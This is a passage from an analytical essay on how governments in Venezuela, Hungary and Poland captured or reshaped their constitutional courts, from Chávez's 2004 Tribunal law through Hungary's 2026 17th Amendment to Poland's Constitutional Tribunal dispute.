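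The constitution requires a two-thirds majority in the Assembly to change laws of this kind, so the opposition could have blocked the law, but the governing coalition passed it by a simple majority. Only the Tribunal could enforce the requirement, and Chávez's allies already controlled its Constitutional Chamber. Chávez's coalition held together, whereas Roosevelt had failed because senators in his own party turned against him. Voters did not punish Chávez either, and he won the August 2004 referendum with about 59 per cent of the vote.

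*Court-packing and democratic decay* (Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri, 2023) argues that the harm done by packing a court depends partly on the motives of the people who pack it, and that packing can badly damage democracy but doesn't always do so. Venezuela's government packed the Tribunal while the judges were deciding whether voters could remove the president, so it had far more at stake than a few statutes.

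### The government's defence

Chávez's supporters argued that they were replacing a corrupt judiciary with the people's approval. This was largely true in 1999, when voters endorsed the constituent assembly and the new constitution, and few people wanted to keep the old judges.

Defenders of the 2004 law relied mainly on the coup. Officials told Human Rights Watch that opposition judges followed their politics instead of the law, and cited the decision not to try the officers. Upside Down World's *Smoke and Mirrors*, a reply to a later Human Rights Watch report, argues that no government could tolerate a supreme court that denied a coup had happened when everyone else recognized it. The complaint is serious, and an American or German government would also have been furious. But the same article concedes that the 2004 law could undermine judicial independence. If the government had only wanted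 impartial judges, it could have nominated people whom two-thirds of the Assembly would accept.

The government also kept ordinary judges' jobs insecure long after it had dismissed the corrupt judges. The constitution requires public competitions for judgeships, and winners receive permanent posts. Competitions began in November 2000, but the authorities suspended them in March 2003, after more than 200 judges had won permanent posts. The Tribunal's president blamed interference by powerful law firms. A former official who had helped design the competitions disputed this and said government officials had pressed him to rig them.

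### Judges without secure posts

In 1997, before Chávez took office, about 40 per cent of Venezuela's judges had permanent posts. By May 2004 only 20 per cent of its 1,732 judges did. The rest were mostly "provisional" judges, who served until someone held a competition for the post, or "temporary" ones, who filled in for absent colleagues. A commission of six Tribunal justices appointed and removed them. When one dismissed judge appealed, the commission replied that its power to remove temporary judges had "no substantive limit whatsoever".

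In early 2004 three Caracas judges ordered the release of people whom security forces had detained during anti-government protests. On 2 March, within days of their rulings, the commission dismissed all three without a hearing. Appeal courts later upheld the releases. A government that can remove judges this way hardly needs to defy a trial court, because most judges will see the risk of ruling against it.

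A judge could be jailed as well as dismissed. In December 2009 María Lourdes Afiuni released a banker, Eligio Cedeño, whom the authorities had held for almost three years without completing his trial. UN experts had called his detention arbitrary. Police arrested Afiuni the same day, and Chávez demanded on television that she spend 30 years in prison. She spent more than a year in a women's prison and was then held under house arrest. In 2019 a court sentenced her to five years for corruption, although prosecutors never showed that she had taken money.

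Venezuela was still filling courts with judges who lacked permanent posts more than sixteen years after her arrest. In June 2026, the Tribunal swore in another group that included provisional and substitute judges (Diaz, 2026, *Juramentados nuevos jueces e inspectores de tribunales en el país*).

The insecurity of ordinary judges matters for deciding when the capture happened. Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) compared Venezuela's V-Dem scores from 1960 to 2021 with an average of 17 other countries, mostly in Latin America, weighted to match Venezuela's scores before 1999. They then measured how far Venezuela fell below that average. They conclude that the worst damage came in 1999 and that the 2004 law only entrenched it.

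The 1999 date may be too early. Experts who score 1999 today know what happened afterwards, which may influence their scores. The ratings of the high court's independence were already falling before Chávez took office, from 1.24 in 1993 to 0.45 in 1998, on a scale where 0 is about the world average. In the study's table of earlier scores, most of the figures for 1997 and 1998 are identical to those for 1960 and 1961, which looks like a copying error, though it may not have affected the estimates. The Tribunal's own conduct suggests two dates. Ordinary judges lost their job security in 1999, but the government could still lose important cases in the highest court until 2004.

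### What 45,474 decisions show

Antonio Canova González and three other Venezuelan lawyers tried to measure what the packed Tribunal did by counting every decision that its Constitutional, Political-Administrative and Electoral Chambers issued from 2005 to 2013. Their organization, Un Estado de Derecho, summarized the results for the UN Human Rights Committee in *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015).

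The study's figures show that most of the 45,474 decisions it covered were procedural or had nothing to do with the legality of government acts, and that some people who sued public bodies won. Caracas Chronicles' *What's the 45475th stripe to a tiger* (2015) wrongly claimed that the government had not lost any of these cases, and the study became famous in this simplified form.

| Chamber | All decisions | Decisions on challenges to public bodies | Challenges that succeeded at least in part |
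|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | 20,798 | about 1,870 | about 130 |
| Political-Administrative | 22,813 | 1,560 | 207 |
| Electoral | 1,863 | 50 | 12 |

The Constitutional Chamber's figures in the last two columns are calculated from rounded percentages. The Political-Administrative Chamber's figures cover final judgments in suits to annul official acts or win damages.

In the Constitutional Chamber, most of the successful suits to annul laws concerned state laws and municipal by-laws. The chamber struck down two of the president's decrees, one on ports and one on the state's legal office, but never upheld a complaint that he had violated someone's constitutional rights. The Political-Administrative Chamber never questioned an expropriation and never awarded more than $200,000 against a public body. Owners of seized companies had better prospects abroad, where creditors have pursued Venezuelan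 assets. In the Electoral Chamber, nine of the 12 successful challenges set government candidates or their allies against the opposition, and the government's side won eight of those nine.

The Political-Administrative Chamber's treatment of private parties and public bodies differed most clearly in its rulings on interim orders, which protect one side until the chamber decides the case. It granted 17 of the 966 requests that private parties made against public bodies, and 99 of the 100 that public bodies made against private parties.

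The researchers were open critics of the government, and they had no similar count for the years before 2004 or for other countries. Governments win most lawsuits in many places, so a success rate of one in ten for annulment suits would not by itself prove that the government controlled the court. People with strong cases against the government may also have stopped bringing them, which could skew the figures in either direction depending on who gave up first. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the government losing no major case in nine turbulent years.

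Sánchez Urribarri (2011), in *Courts between democracy and hybrid authoritarianism*, gives several reasons why rulers of formerly democratic countries often capture courts instead of closing them. Rulers lose legitimacy when they close a court, people are used to bringing disputes there, and judges can help suppress dissent. *High Courts and Autocratic Consolidation*, which covers the Tribunal under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, adds that a loyal court can settle conflicts inside the regime. Such a court may also help the regime persuade its allies that it will keep its commitments, though probably not allies who fear the regime itself.

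### A court against an elected legislature

On 6 December 2015, during an economic collapse, the opposition won 112 of the National Assembly's 167 seats, exactly the number it needed for a two-thirds majority, with which it could have removed justices. The outgoing Assembly, which had a few weeks left, appointed 13 new justices on 23 December, after a group of sitting ones had retired early. The government's legislators had used the same tactic in December 2010, after an election that cost them their two-thirds majority.

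A week later the Electoral Chamber suspended the results in the state of Amazonas, citing alleged vote buying. Three of the affected deputies belonged to the opposition, which no longer had 112 seats without them. When the Assembly swore them in anyway, the Tribunal held it in contempt and declared its acts void for as long as they sat. The three soon stepped down, but the Assembly swore them in again in July 2016, and the Tribunal repeated its finding. The authorities never held a new vote in Amazonas.

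Courts usually need contempt powers because they have no other way to make powerful people obey. The Tribunal used contempt against the Assembly to free the president from legislative control. In October 2016, for example, it allowed Maduro to adopt the national budget without the Assembly's approval. The Assembly could pass laws and hold debates, but officials treated its votes as having no effect.

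In late March 2017 the Constitutional Chamber went further and ruled that it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself, or choose another body to do so, while the contempt lasted. Foreign governments protested, as did Attorney General Luisa Ortega Díaz, until then an ally of the government. Within three days the chamber withdrew the most controversial passages, but the contempt finding remained, so the Assembly regained very little power. The International Commission of Jurists, an organization of judges and lawyers, called the Tribunal "an instrument of the Executive Branch" in the subtitle of *The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela* (2017).

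That July the Assembly swore in 33 judges of its own. The Tribunal rejected the appointments and warned the legislators that they could face criminal charges (Eje Central, *Asamblea de Venezuela juramenta a Tribunal alterno*). The Assembly's judges had a better claim to democratic support than Maduro's, but no police officer would carry out their orders.

The Tribunal continued to weaken the opposition before elections. In June 2020 it took the Assembly's place in appointing a new electoral council and removed the leaders of two major opposition parties. Sanchez Urribarri (2020), in *The Constitutional Chamber's Recent Decisions to Enable Legislative Elections in Autocratic Venezuela*, expected the Tribunal to remain essential to the regime's efforts to consolidate its rule.

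After the presidential election of July 2024, the electoral council declared Maduro the winner but never published results for each polling station. The opposition published tally sheets from more than 80 per cent of the voting machines, which gave its candidate, Edmundo González, about two-thirds of the votes. Maduro asked the Tribunal to review the election, and on 22 August it confirmed his victory. According to *Judicial system*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency, the leadership the Tribunal chose that year included three judges who had earlier run for office for the ruling party.

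The theory that governments obey courts because they fear a public backlash explains little of the Venezuelan government's behaviour after 2015. Voters were angry enough to punish the government in that year's election, but the Tribunal then cancelled much of the effect of their votes. A captured court can therefore remove the threat of punishment by voters that makes other governments obey.

### What a party that fears prison wants from judges

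In December 2015, just after badly losing an election, Maduro's party appointed loyalists to the Supreme Court. Political insurance theory seems to predict the opposite, because a ruling party in that position might soon face prosecution and should want judges whom its opponents would also respect.

One explanation is that a fair court protects former rulers from revenge but not from justified charges. Suppose that staying in power is worth 1 to a ruling party and losing power without protection is worth −1. The party's chance of staying in power is 40 per cent with a fair court and 70 per cent with a captured one. If a fair court would protect the party's leaders after a defeat and make losing worth 0.2, a fair court is worth 0.52 on average and a captured one 0.4, so the party should accept the fair court. But if the leaders have committed crimes for which fair judges would imprison them,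 losing under a fair court might be worth −0.8. The fair court is then worth −0.08 on average, and the captured court, still worth 0.4, is better for them.

Venezuela's leaders had good reason to fear fair judges. The UN Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights both found that the judiciary had systematically facilitated arbitrary detention and the persecution of opponents, according to JURIST's *Venezuela National Assembly expands judicial nominations committee in step toward Supreme Court* (2026). Each new abuse added to the charges the leaders might face, which made it more dangerous for them to give up control of the court.

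The loyal justices helped the governing party mainly by preventing its defeat. Their 12-year terms might also have protected the party after a defeat, but not reliably, because a new majority could have dismissed them or added seats, as the party itself had done.

### After Maduro

The Tribunal could not protect Maduro from US forces, who captured him and his wife in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and took them to New York to face criminal charges. The Tribunal ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over as acting president. If a president permanently leaves office in the first four years of a term, the constitution requires an election within 30 days, but Rodríguez was still acting president in October. Her brother Jorge heads the National Assembly.

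The Assembly had chosen the justices then in office in 2022, after cutting the Tribunal from 32 seats to 20. *The Twenty* (2022), in Caracas Chronicles, reported that 12 of the 20 had already been justices. Five of those 12 had joined in December 2015. In *Venezuela the new Supreme Tribunal appointment process must be carried out*, the International Commission of Jurists objected that the change unconstitutionally extended terms due to end in 2026 or 2027.

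The government now plans to fill a Tribunal of 32 justices again. In June 2026 Venezuelan and international groups complained about the selection process in WOLA's *Civil organizations demand transparency and citizen participation in the election of Venezuela's* (2026) and asked for clear rules and public participation. Later that month two earthquakes struck the country, and the Assembly restarted the process. In August, in talks the United States had pressed for, the Assembly's delegates and former opposition legislators agreed to change how the Assembly selects justices. That month Runrun.es' *Incorporaciones de magistrados suplentes en TSJ viola orden establecido en la ley* (2026) reported that the Tribunal was bringing in substitute justices in violation of its own law.

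The reform enlarged the candidate-screening committee from 21 members to 23 and gave people from outside the legislature a majority of 12 to 11. On 22 October the Assembly swore in the 12 outside members, one of whom works for Foro Penal, a group that monitors political prisoners. Eight of the 11 legislators are allied with the government, according to Independent en Español's *Asamblea Nacional de Venezuela juramenta a miembros de comité de selección*. Orinoco Tribune's *Venezuela's National Assembly Swears in Members of Judicial Nominations Committee* quotes Jorge Rodríguez as telling the members that the Tribunal should serve all Venezuelans and not "political partialities or economic groups".

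The committee only draws up the list of candidates, and the Assembly still chooses the justices. The governing party's majority there is so large that a two-thirds rule would not give the opposition a veto. The party has more reason than in 2015 to compromise as insurance against losing power, because it can no longer count on judges to keep it in office. If it appoints justices whom the opposition trusts, however, American pressure could explain that as well as insurance could.

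## Hungary's Constitutional Court since 2010

Chávez's supporters had to ignore a two-thirds rule in Venezuela's constitution to pack its highest court. Hungary's Fidesz party had no such obstacle, because in 2010 it won two-thirds of the seats in parliament and could rewrite the constitution alone. Its leader, Viktor Orbán, governed for the next 16 years. In April 2026 a new party, Tisza, also won a two-thirds majority and began to use the same power against judges Fidesz had chosen.

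### Two-thirds of the seats from 53 per cent of the vote

The politicians who negotiated Hungary's exit from communism in 1989 let two-thirds of parliament amend the constitution, expecting this to require several parties to agree. But the electoral system rewarded the largest party. In 2010, single-member districts elected 176 of the 386 members of parliament. Fidesz, running with the small Christian Democratic party, won about 53 per cent of the list vote. Three other parties divided most of the remaining vote, so Fidesz won 173 of the districts. With 90 more seats from party lists, it had 263, five more than it needed to amend the constitution.

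In 1995 a governing coalition with more than two-thirds of the seats had tried to guard against this by adding a rule that parliament could set the procedure for writing a new constitution only by a four-fifths vote. But a two-thirds vote was enough to repeal the rule, and Fidesz's majority repealed it in July 2010. In April 2011 that majority adopted a new constitution, with no opposition members voting for it.

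Fidesz also rewrote the electoral law. The new law adds the surplus votes of winning district candidates to their party's national list, which helps the leading party. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that Tisza's victory in 2026 almost mirrored Fidesz's in 2022.

| Election | Largest party | Share of list vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
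| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 70% |

### Capture by constitutional amendment

Until 2010, a committee with one member from each party in parliament nominated constitutional judges, so a governing party needed support from other parties. In July 2010, Fidesz amended the constitution to divide the committee's places in proportion to each party's seats in parliament. It could then nominate and elect judges on its own.

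In October 2010 the court struck down a 98 per cent tax on large severance payments to public employees, because it applied to money they had already received. Fidesz's parliamentary leader proposed limiting the court's powers the same day. Three weeks later parliament amended the constitution so that the court could review budget and tax laws only for violations of a few rights, such as human dignity and freedom of religion. The list left out property and equality, the rights a taxpayer would usually rely on. Parliament then passed the tax again and extended it back five years. In May 2011 the court struck down most of its retroactive effect on grounds of human dignity, but few tax laws are harsh enough for that argument. The new constitution kept the restriction for as long as public debt exceeded half of national income.

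In 2011 Fidesz enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, lengthened their terms from nine years to 12 and let parliament choose the court's president. By the spring of 2013 judges elected under the new rules had a majority.

The older judges resisted while they could. In December 2012 the court annulled many of the "transitional provisions" that Fidesz had added to the constitution, because many of them were not transitional. In March 2013 parliament responded with the Fourth Amendment, which wrote most of them into the constitution's main text. The amendment also barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments and repealed all its rulings from before 2012. Laws that those rulings had struck down stayed void, but judges could no longer simply cite the rulings as precedent. The court soon held that it could still use their reasoning where the constitution's wording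 had not changed.

Each of these steps was lawful in form. The judges might have declared some of the amendments unconstitutional, but in 2011 they had ruled that they could not review an amendment's content. Even if they had claimed that power, parliament could have responded with another amendment.

The captured court could also delay ruling on the government's actions instead of upholding them. In 2017 opposition legislators challenged a law aimed at the Central European University, a private university in Budapest. The court suspended the case until the EU Court of Justice had ruled on the same law. The EU court ruled against Hungary in October 2020, about a year after the university began moving its teaching to Vienna.

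Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority after two by-election defeats in 2015 and did not regain it until the 2018 election. In 2016 its constitutional amendment on migration failed by two votes, and it filled four vacancies on the court only after reaching an agreement with a small green party. The supermajority rule therefore made parties negotiate, as its designers had hoped, only while no single party held two-thirds of the seats.

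### Judges who won in European courts

Fidesz also changed the ordinary courts, which decide most lawsuits. It lowered their judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, starting in January 2012. Roughly a tenth of the judges had to leave within a year, including many court presidents. A new National Judicial Office gained wide powers to choose their successors, and its head was married to a Fidesz politician who had helped write the constitution.

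The retired judges won in two courts. In July 2012 the Constitutional Court, where Fidesz's appointees were not yet a majority, struck down the lower retirement age. In November the EU Court of Justice held that Hungary had discriminated by age because it had lowered the age without a transition.

In 2013 parliament set a new retirement age of 65, to be phased in over ten years, and let the retired judges choose between returning and taking a year's pay as compensation. But successors who had filled leading posts kept them, so a former court president could usually return only as an ordinary judge. Some of the retired judges had also started drawing pensions or lost interest in the job. Only a minority, probably about a quarter, went back to the bench. The European Commission, the EU's executive, accepted the new law and closed the case. This would appear as compliance in a count of rulings,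 although the government had replaced most of the judges it set out to remove.

András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, had publicly criticized the lower retirement age. When the new constitution took effect, parliament renamed his court and ended his term three and a half years early. A new rule required his successor to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary, and Baka's 17 years on the European Court of Human Rights did not count. He complained to that court, which held in *Baka v. Hungary* (2016) that Hungary had punished him for his opinions and had denied him any court in which to contest his dismissal, since the constitution itself had ended his term. He received €70,000 in damages and €30,000 in costs but was not reinstated.

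Enough independent judges remained in the ordinary courts for the government to keep losing some cases. Several cities had sued over the "solidarity contribution", a national tax on municipalities. On 3 February 2026, two months before the election, the government used emergency powers to end these lawsuits by decree. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), a statement of 12 February, counted at least four such cities, including Budapest, all led by independents or the opposition. The decree called the tax's collection a mere "technical process" and so barred the courts from reviewing it, although the Supreme Court had confirmed their jurisdiction in 2025.

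The Budapest court hearing one of the cases refused to treat it as over and kept its March hearing date. It announced that it would ask both the Constitutional Court and the EU Court of Justice to review the decree. At least one other judge postponed hearings. The US Congress had similarly barred gold bondholders from suing in 1935, but that took a statute, while Orbán's government acted by decree, without a vote in parliament.

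### Fines and frozen funds

The EU can fine member states that disobey its Court of Justice. In June 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for failing to carry out a 2020 ruling on the treatment of asylum seekers. Orbán refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU payments to Hungary. By the April 2026 election the daily fines alone had reached about €670 million.

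Much larger sums depended on corruption controls and the courts. In December 2022 the EU froze about €6.3 billion in regional development funds for Hungary, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). It also withheld money from its pandemic recovery fund. In 2023 Orbán's government strengthened the council through which judges supervise the administration of the courts, and the Commission then unblocked about €10 billion of other funds. But the government did not meet the remaining conditions, and by the end of 2025 about €2 billion of the frozen €6.3 billion had expired.

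Most of the rest became available only after he lost. On 13 October 2026 the member states released the remaining €4.2 billion. Adevărul's *Comisia Europeană deblochează miliardele Ungariei din PNRR* reports that on 20 November the Commission found Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for €10 billion of recovery money, including the restoration of judicial independence. The unmet condition was a report on tax rules. Member states still have to approve that payment, and another €2.2 billion remains blocked over academic freedom and LGBTI rights, according to Таралеж's *Европейската комисия одобри отпускането на близо 10 млрд. евро за Унгария* (2026).

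The EU had leverage because Hungary needed its money, yet Orbán went without billions for more than three years. The loss may have contributed to his defeat by weakening the economy. Even so, only an election changed the government's behaviour, and the cities and judges who had won in court could not have counted on its outcome.

### Tisza uses the same power

Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, belonged to Fidesz until 2024. He promised to dismantle Orbán's system and asked two of its senior officials to resign, but both refused. Tamás Sulyok, Hungary's president, had led the Constitutional Court before a Fidesz parliament elected him to the presidency in 2024. Péter Polt, the court's new president, had been Hungary's chief prosecutor for most of the previous 25 years, and his 12-year term as a judge had begun only in 2025.

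On 22 June the government published a 17th Amendment to the 2011 constitution and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to six, while Fidesz boycotted the session (news agency caption in Šaravanja, 2026, *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*). The amendment ended Sulyok's term at once. It also set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed Polt and three colleagues on 1 September. A fifth judge, the former Fidesz defence minister Csaba Hende, had already lost his seat under the amendment in July.

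Several of the new rules restored those that Fidesz had abolished.

| Rule | Before 2010 | Under Fidesz | After the 17th Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Length of term | 9 years | 12 years | 9 years |
| Age limit | 70 | None from 2013 | 70 |
| Who chooses the court's president | The judges | Parliament | The judges |
| Can a party with two-thirds fill seats alone? | No | Yes | Yes |

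Tisza did not restore the old protection against one-party nominations. On 27 July parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a law professor, to Hende's seat by 138 votes to six. Tisza had announced his candidacy only days earlier. ČT24 reported that Amnesty International objected that parliament had 60 days to fill the seat and that one party had again made the choice without consulting others.

On 15 September parliament elected five more judges by 137 votes to six. Four replaced Polt and the colleagues who left with him, and the fifth was to replace a judge whose normal term ended in November. The far-right party Mi Hazánk proposed five other candidates, but the parliamentary committee that heard them supported none. ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026) reports that one of the new judges, Miklós Ligeti, told the committee that the court had been taken captive. Ligeti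 had been legal director of the Hungarian branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. Another new judge, the constitutional scholar Nóra Chronowski, said she would see striking down a law as a sign that the constitutional transition had succeeded.

The judges elected Sonnevend as the court's president on 2 November. He won 11 votes to one, with two abstentions, according to Infostart's *Patyi András is kapott voksot az Alkotmánybíróság elnökválasztásán* (2026). Tisza had elected only six judges by then, so at least five of his votes came from judges elected under Fidesz. Those judges may have respected him or seen that opposing him was pointless.

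In late November, nine of the 15 judges were still Orbán-era appointees. More of them will soon reach 70, and according to Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes* (2026), only about five are expected to remain in 2028. If Tisza keeps its two-thirds majority, it will then have chosen most of the court within about two years of taking office, compared with almost three years for Fidesz.

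### Whether a captured court can be repaired by its own rules

Tisza packed the court by emptying five seats early, though it added no new ones. Supporters of the 17th Amendment therefore have to argue that court-packing is sometimes justified.

Their best argument is that the Constitutional Court would otherwise have decided whether the removals went ahead. The constitution already allowed parliament to impeach the president, but the court, led by Polt, would have conducted the trial. Polt and the other judges removed in September would also have ruled on any ordinary law that shortened their own terms. Accepting the court's authority over its own reform would have given a veto to the judges who benefited from the capture. Waiting for their terms to end would have let the court obstruct the new majority for most of the majority's time in office. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law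 Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the removal of Sulyok and Polt a "perilous but necessary adventure".

In *Hungary* (2026), a statement of 25 June, Human Rights Watch accepts that the government had a mandate to reverse Fidesz's stacking of institutions, but objects to how it did so. It compares the new age limit to the one Fidesz imposed on judges in 2011. In 2013, Fidesz abolished the limit for constitutional judges so that five it favoured could stay. Human Rights Watch would have preferred impeachment, real consultation and more time, because "the ends do not justify the means". It does not explain how impeachment could have worked before a captured court.

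The comparison with 2011 is partly fair. An age limit of 70 is ordinary for a high court, and this one restored an older rule, whereas retirement at 62 forced out judges in the middle of their careers. But the EU Court of Justice had objected to how suddenly Hungary lowered the age to 62, and Polt and his colleagues also had less than two months between the vote and the end of their terms. Ministers also made little effort to present the rule as neutral. László Gajdos, the environment minister, accused Polt of having shielded corrupt politicians as chief prosecutor and celebrated that the amendment ended his protection, according to Balaton Zeitung's *Gajdos*. The accusation, if true, would be a reason to investigate Polt, but it does not explain why three other judges had to leave at 70.

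Fidesz calls the amendment autocratic. In October its legislators gave European lawyers an analysis arguing that ending five judges' terms early undermined the court's independence, and that new term limits bar some former legislators from standing again (summarized in Ancsy (2026), *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten*). Fidesz did much the same while it governed, which weakens its complaint but does not refute it. Péter Hack, a constitutional lawyer and former liberal politician, is harder to dismiss as partisan. *Abszolút önkény* (2026), an article in the pro-Fidesz daily Magyar Nemzet, quotes him as saying that no European country had removed a president in this way since 1950.

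Tisza can reply that it won more votes than any other party in the history of Hungarian democracy, on a turnout of 79 per cent. Sadurski doubts that this settles much, because Tisza won 70 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote. Its power to change the constitution without other parties' support came from an electoral bonus that Fidesz had designed for itself.

The haste is easier to criticize than the aim. The government did have to prove by 30 September that it had met the conditions for the recovery money, and Sulyok could have sent new laws to Polt's court for review before signing them, which might have delayed some of them past that date. But the deadline hardly explains why the public had only five days to comment on the amendment, or why Tisza rushed to fill Hende's seat when it had two months.

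Those European lawyers were from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional lawyers, whose opinions are not binding. In June, Sulyok had asked it whether parliament could remove a president for political reasons. The commission first planned an urgent opinion, but on the day parliament passed the amendment, it announced that it would follow its ordinary timetable. Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reports that it later postponed the opinion from October to its meeting on 11 and 12 December and, at the government's request, also took on questions about a new constitution. By the December meeting, Sulyok will have been out of office for almost five months. While in power, Fidesz itself took little notice of the commission's opinions, according to Eörsi (2026), in *Sulyok a Velencei Bizottságnál is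 rossz helyen keresi vélt igazát*.

The new judges' decisions will be better evidence than the way they were elected. In late November the Christian Democrats, who had boycotted the judges' election as unlawful, turned to the court over a child-protection law. A bill then before parliament would end the guarantee that the court's budget cannot fall below the previous year's. Infostart's *Fontos védőhálót veszíthet el az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) notes that separate rules would still protect the judges' salaries. Still, a government that wanted to show respect for the judges would probably leave the court's budget alone.

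### A new constitution and the promises made under it

Magyar plans to replace the 2011 constitution. His government has drafted a bill on the procedure that provides for public consultation and a supervisory body, which would include universities and constitutional institutions. The government expects the process to take at least a year and end in a referendum (Bódog (2026), *A Miniszterelnökség szerint tudják tartani az ígéretet*). Fidesz adopted the 2011 constitution without a referendum, and Tisza has enough votes to do the same with a new one.

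A referendum would give Tisza's opponents some power over the result. Under the current rules, at least half of the 8.1 million eligible voters, or about 4.05 million people, must cast valid votes. Tisza won 3.3 million votes in April, so even if all its voters took part, it would need about 750,000 others. Magyar Nemzet's *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026) suggests that Fidesz and Mi Hazánk could defeat the constitution by calling for a boycott. Tisza therefore has a reason to offer its opponents something they would vote for, such as a return to all-party nomination of judges. That rule would also be political insurance for Tisza, since the next party to win two-thirds could otherwise fill the court alone.

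Fidesz gave loyal judges long terms and relied on the two-thirds rule to keep them in place. This protected its people only against opponents without a two-thirds majority. Once Tisza had that majority, it removed five of the judges within five months of the election. By November, two of Orbán's former ministers and his younger brother were in custody on corruption charges, according to Adevărul. They now need fair judges, but Fidesz spent 16 years making it easier for a government to choose partial ones.

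Suppose that in 2010 the Hungarian state had promised someone payments for 20 years, with the Constitutional Court to protect them. A party with two-thirds of the seats in parliament could have replaced the judges, removed the relevant laws from their review, or written the breach of the promise into the constitution. Fidesz did all three in other disputes. The more honest judges who arrived in 2026 might help the recipient now, but the promise is still not secure, because the next party to win two-thirds could remove them just as lawfully.

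The risk to a promise grows the longer it has to last. Suppose that in each four-year parliament there is a 20 per cent chance that one party holds two-thirds of the seats and wants to escape the promise. If the risks are independent, the probability that a 20-year promise survives all five parliaments is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent.

Some countries, such as Sweden, require parliament to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. A party would then have to pass the test twice in a row, and under the same assumptions the promise would have about an 87 per cent chance of surviving. But a party that has won one large majority is more likely to win the next, particularly if it can rewrite the electoral law in the meantime. Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats again in 2014, with fewer votes than in 2010, so a Swedish rule would have delayed its amendments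 by four years without stopping them.

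## Poland's Constitutional Tribunal since 2015

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) captured the Constitutional Tribunal within 14 months of winning the October 2015 election, without the two-thirds majority that Fidesz had used in Hungary to rewrite the constitution around the court. PiS won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, 72 fewer than it needed to amend the constitution. But it could pass ordinary laws, and President Andrzej Duda, who came from the party, would sign them.

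### Ten judges for five seats

The Sejm elects the Tribunal's 15 judges by ordinary majority for single nine-year terms. Three terms were due to end on 6 November 2015 and two more in December. On 8 October, less than three weeks before the election, the outgoing Sejm, led by the centrist Civic Platform, chose successors for all five. It was entitled to fill the three seats that fell vacant before its own term ended on 11 November, but the other two were for the next Sejm to fill.

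Duda swore in none of the five. The new Sejm declared their election void and chose five judges of its own on 2 December, and Duda swore in four of them that night. The next day the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had elected three of its five judges lawfully and two unlawfully. It also held that the president had a duty to swear in judges the Sejm had elected, as Verfassungsblog explained at the time.

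PiS rejected the ruling. It argues that it was correcting the losing side's attempt to entrench its influence, and that the Tribunal had no jurisdiction over the Sejm's choice of judges (Szczerbiak, 2026, *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?*). The complaint about entrenchment was fair for two of the seats. But PiS replaced all five judges, so three of its own, whom Poles call the "understudies", took seats that lawfully belonged to other judges, who never sat.

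### Paralysis by statute

The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, gave the understudies no cases, which left 12 working judges. On 22 December 2015 parliament passed a law that required at least 13 judges to sit in most important cases and a two-thirds majority to strike anything down. If 13 sat, nine had to agree, so the five judges PiS had chosen could have blocked any ruling. The law also made the Tribunal take cases in order of arrival, so a challenge to the law itself would have had to wait behind every older case.

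In March 2016 the 12 judges ignored these rules and struck the law down. A Tribunal ruling takes effect when the government publishes it in the official journal, which the constitution requires it to do at once. Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused, arguing that 12 judges could not issue a valid ruling. Parliament passed more laws on the Tribunal that year, and the government again refused to publish rulings against them.

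The conflict ended in December 2016, when Rzepliński's term expired. Duda appointed one of PiS's judges, Julia Przyłębska, to succeed him, and she admitted the judges PiS had elected to seats that were already filled. After that, the Tribunal rarely obstructed the government. In 2020, at the request of the government's own legislators, it restricted abortion so severely that the government, facing mass protests, waited three months to publish the ruling.

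PiS did not need to amend the constitution because the Tribunal's constitutional protections depended on the cooperation of other officials. The president had to swear in the judges and the government had to print the rulings, and PiS controlled both offices.

### A quick order from Luxembourg

The European Commission objected early to PiS's changes to the Tribunal. In January 2016 it opened its first rule-of-law procedure against a member state, and later that year it issued formal recommendations, which PiS did not follow. In December 2017 it triggered Article 7 of the EU treaty, under which a state can lose its voting rights, but only if all the other members agree that it has seriously breached the EU's values. When PiS began changing the ordinary courts, the Commission had a more effective tool, because it can sue a member state before the EU Court of Justice for breaking EU law. A judgment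 can take a year or more, and by then a government may have replaced the judges in question. The court can therefore issue an interim order requiring the state to suspend the disputed law until the judgment.

An order from the EU court worked well once, in 2018. A new law that year lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. More than a third of them had to leave in July unless Poland's president let them stay. The Supreme Court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, had almost two years of her term left and kept coming to work. In October the EU court ordered Poland to restore the judges. Parliament passed a law doing so in November, and they kept their posts.

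Hungary's retired judges had also won in Luxembourg, but most never returned, because others held their posts by the time the ruling came. The Polish order came less than four months after the forced retirements, before the government had installed a successor to Gersdorf. Obeying it required only a short statute, and PiS did not have to give up anything it had gained.

### A million euros a day

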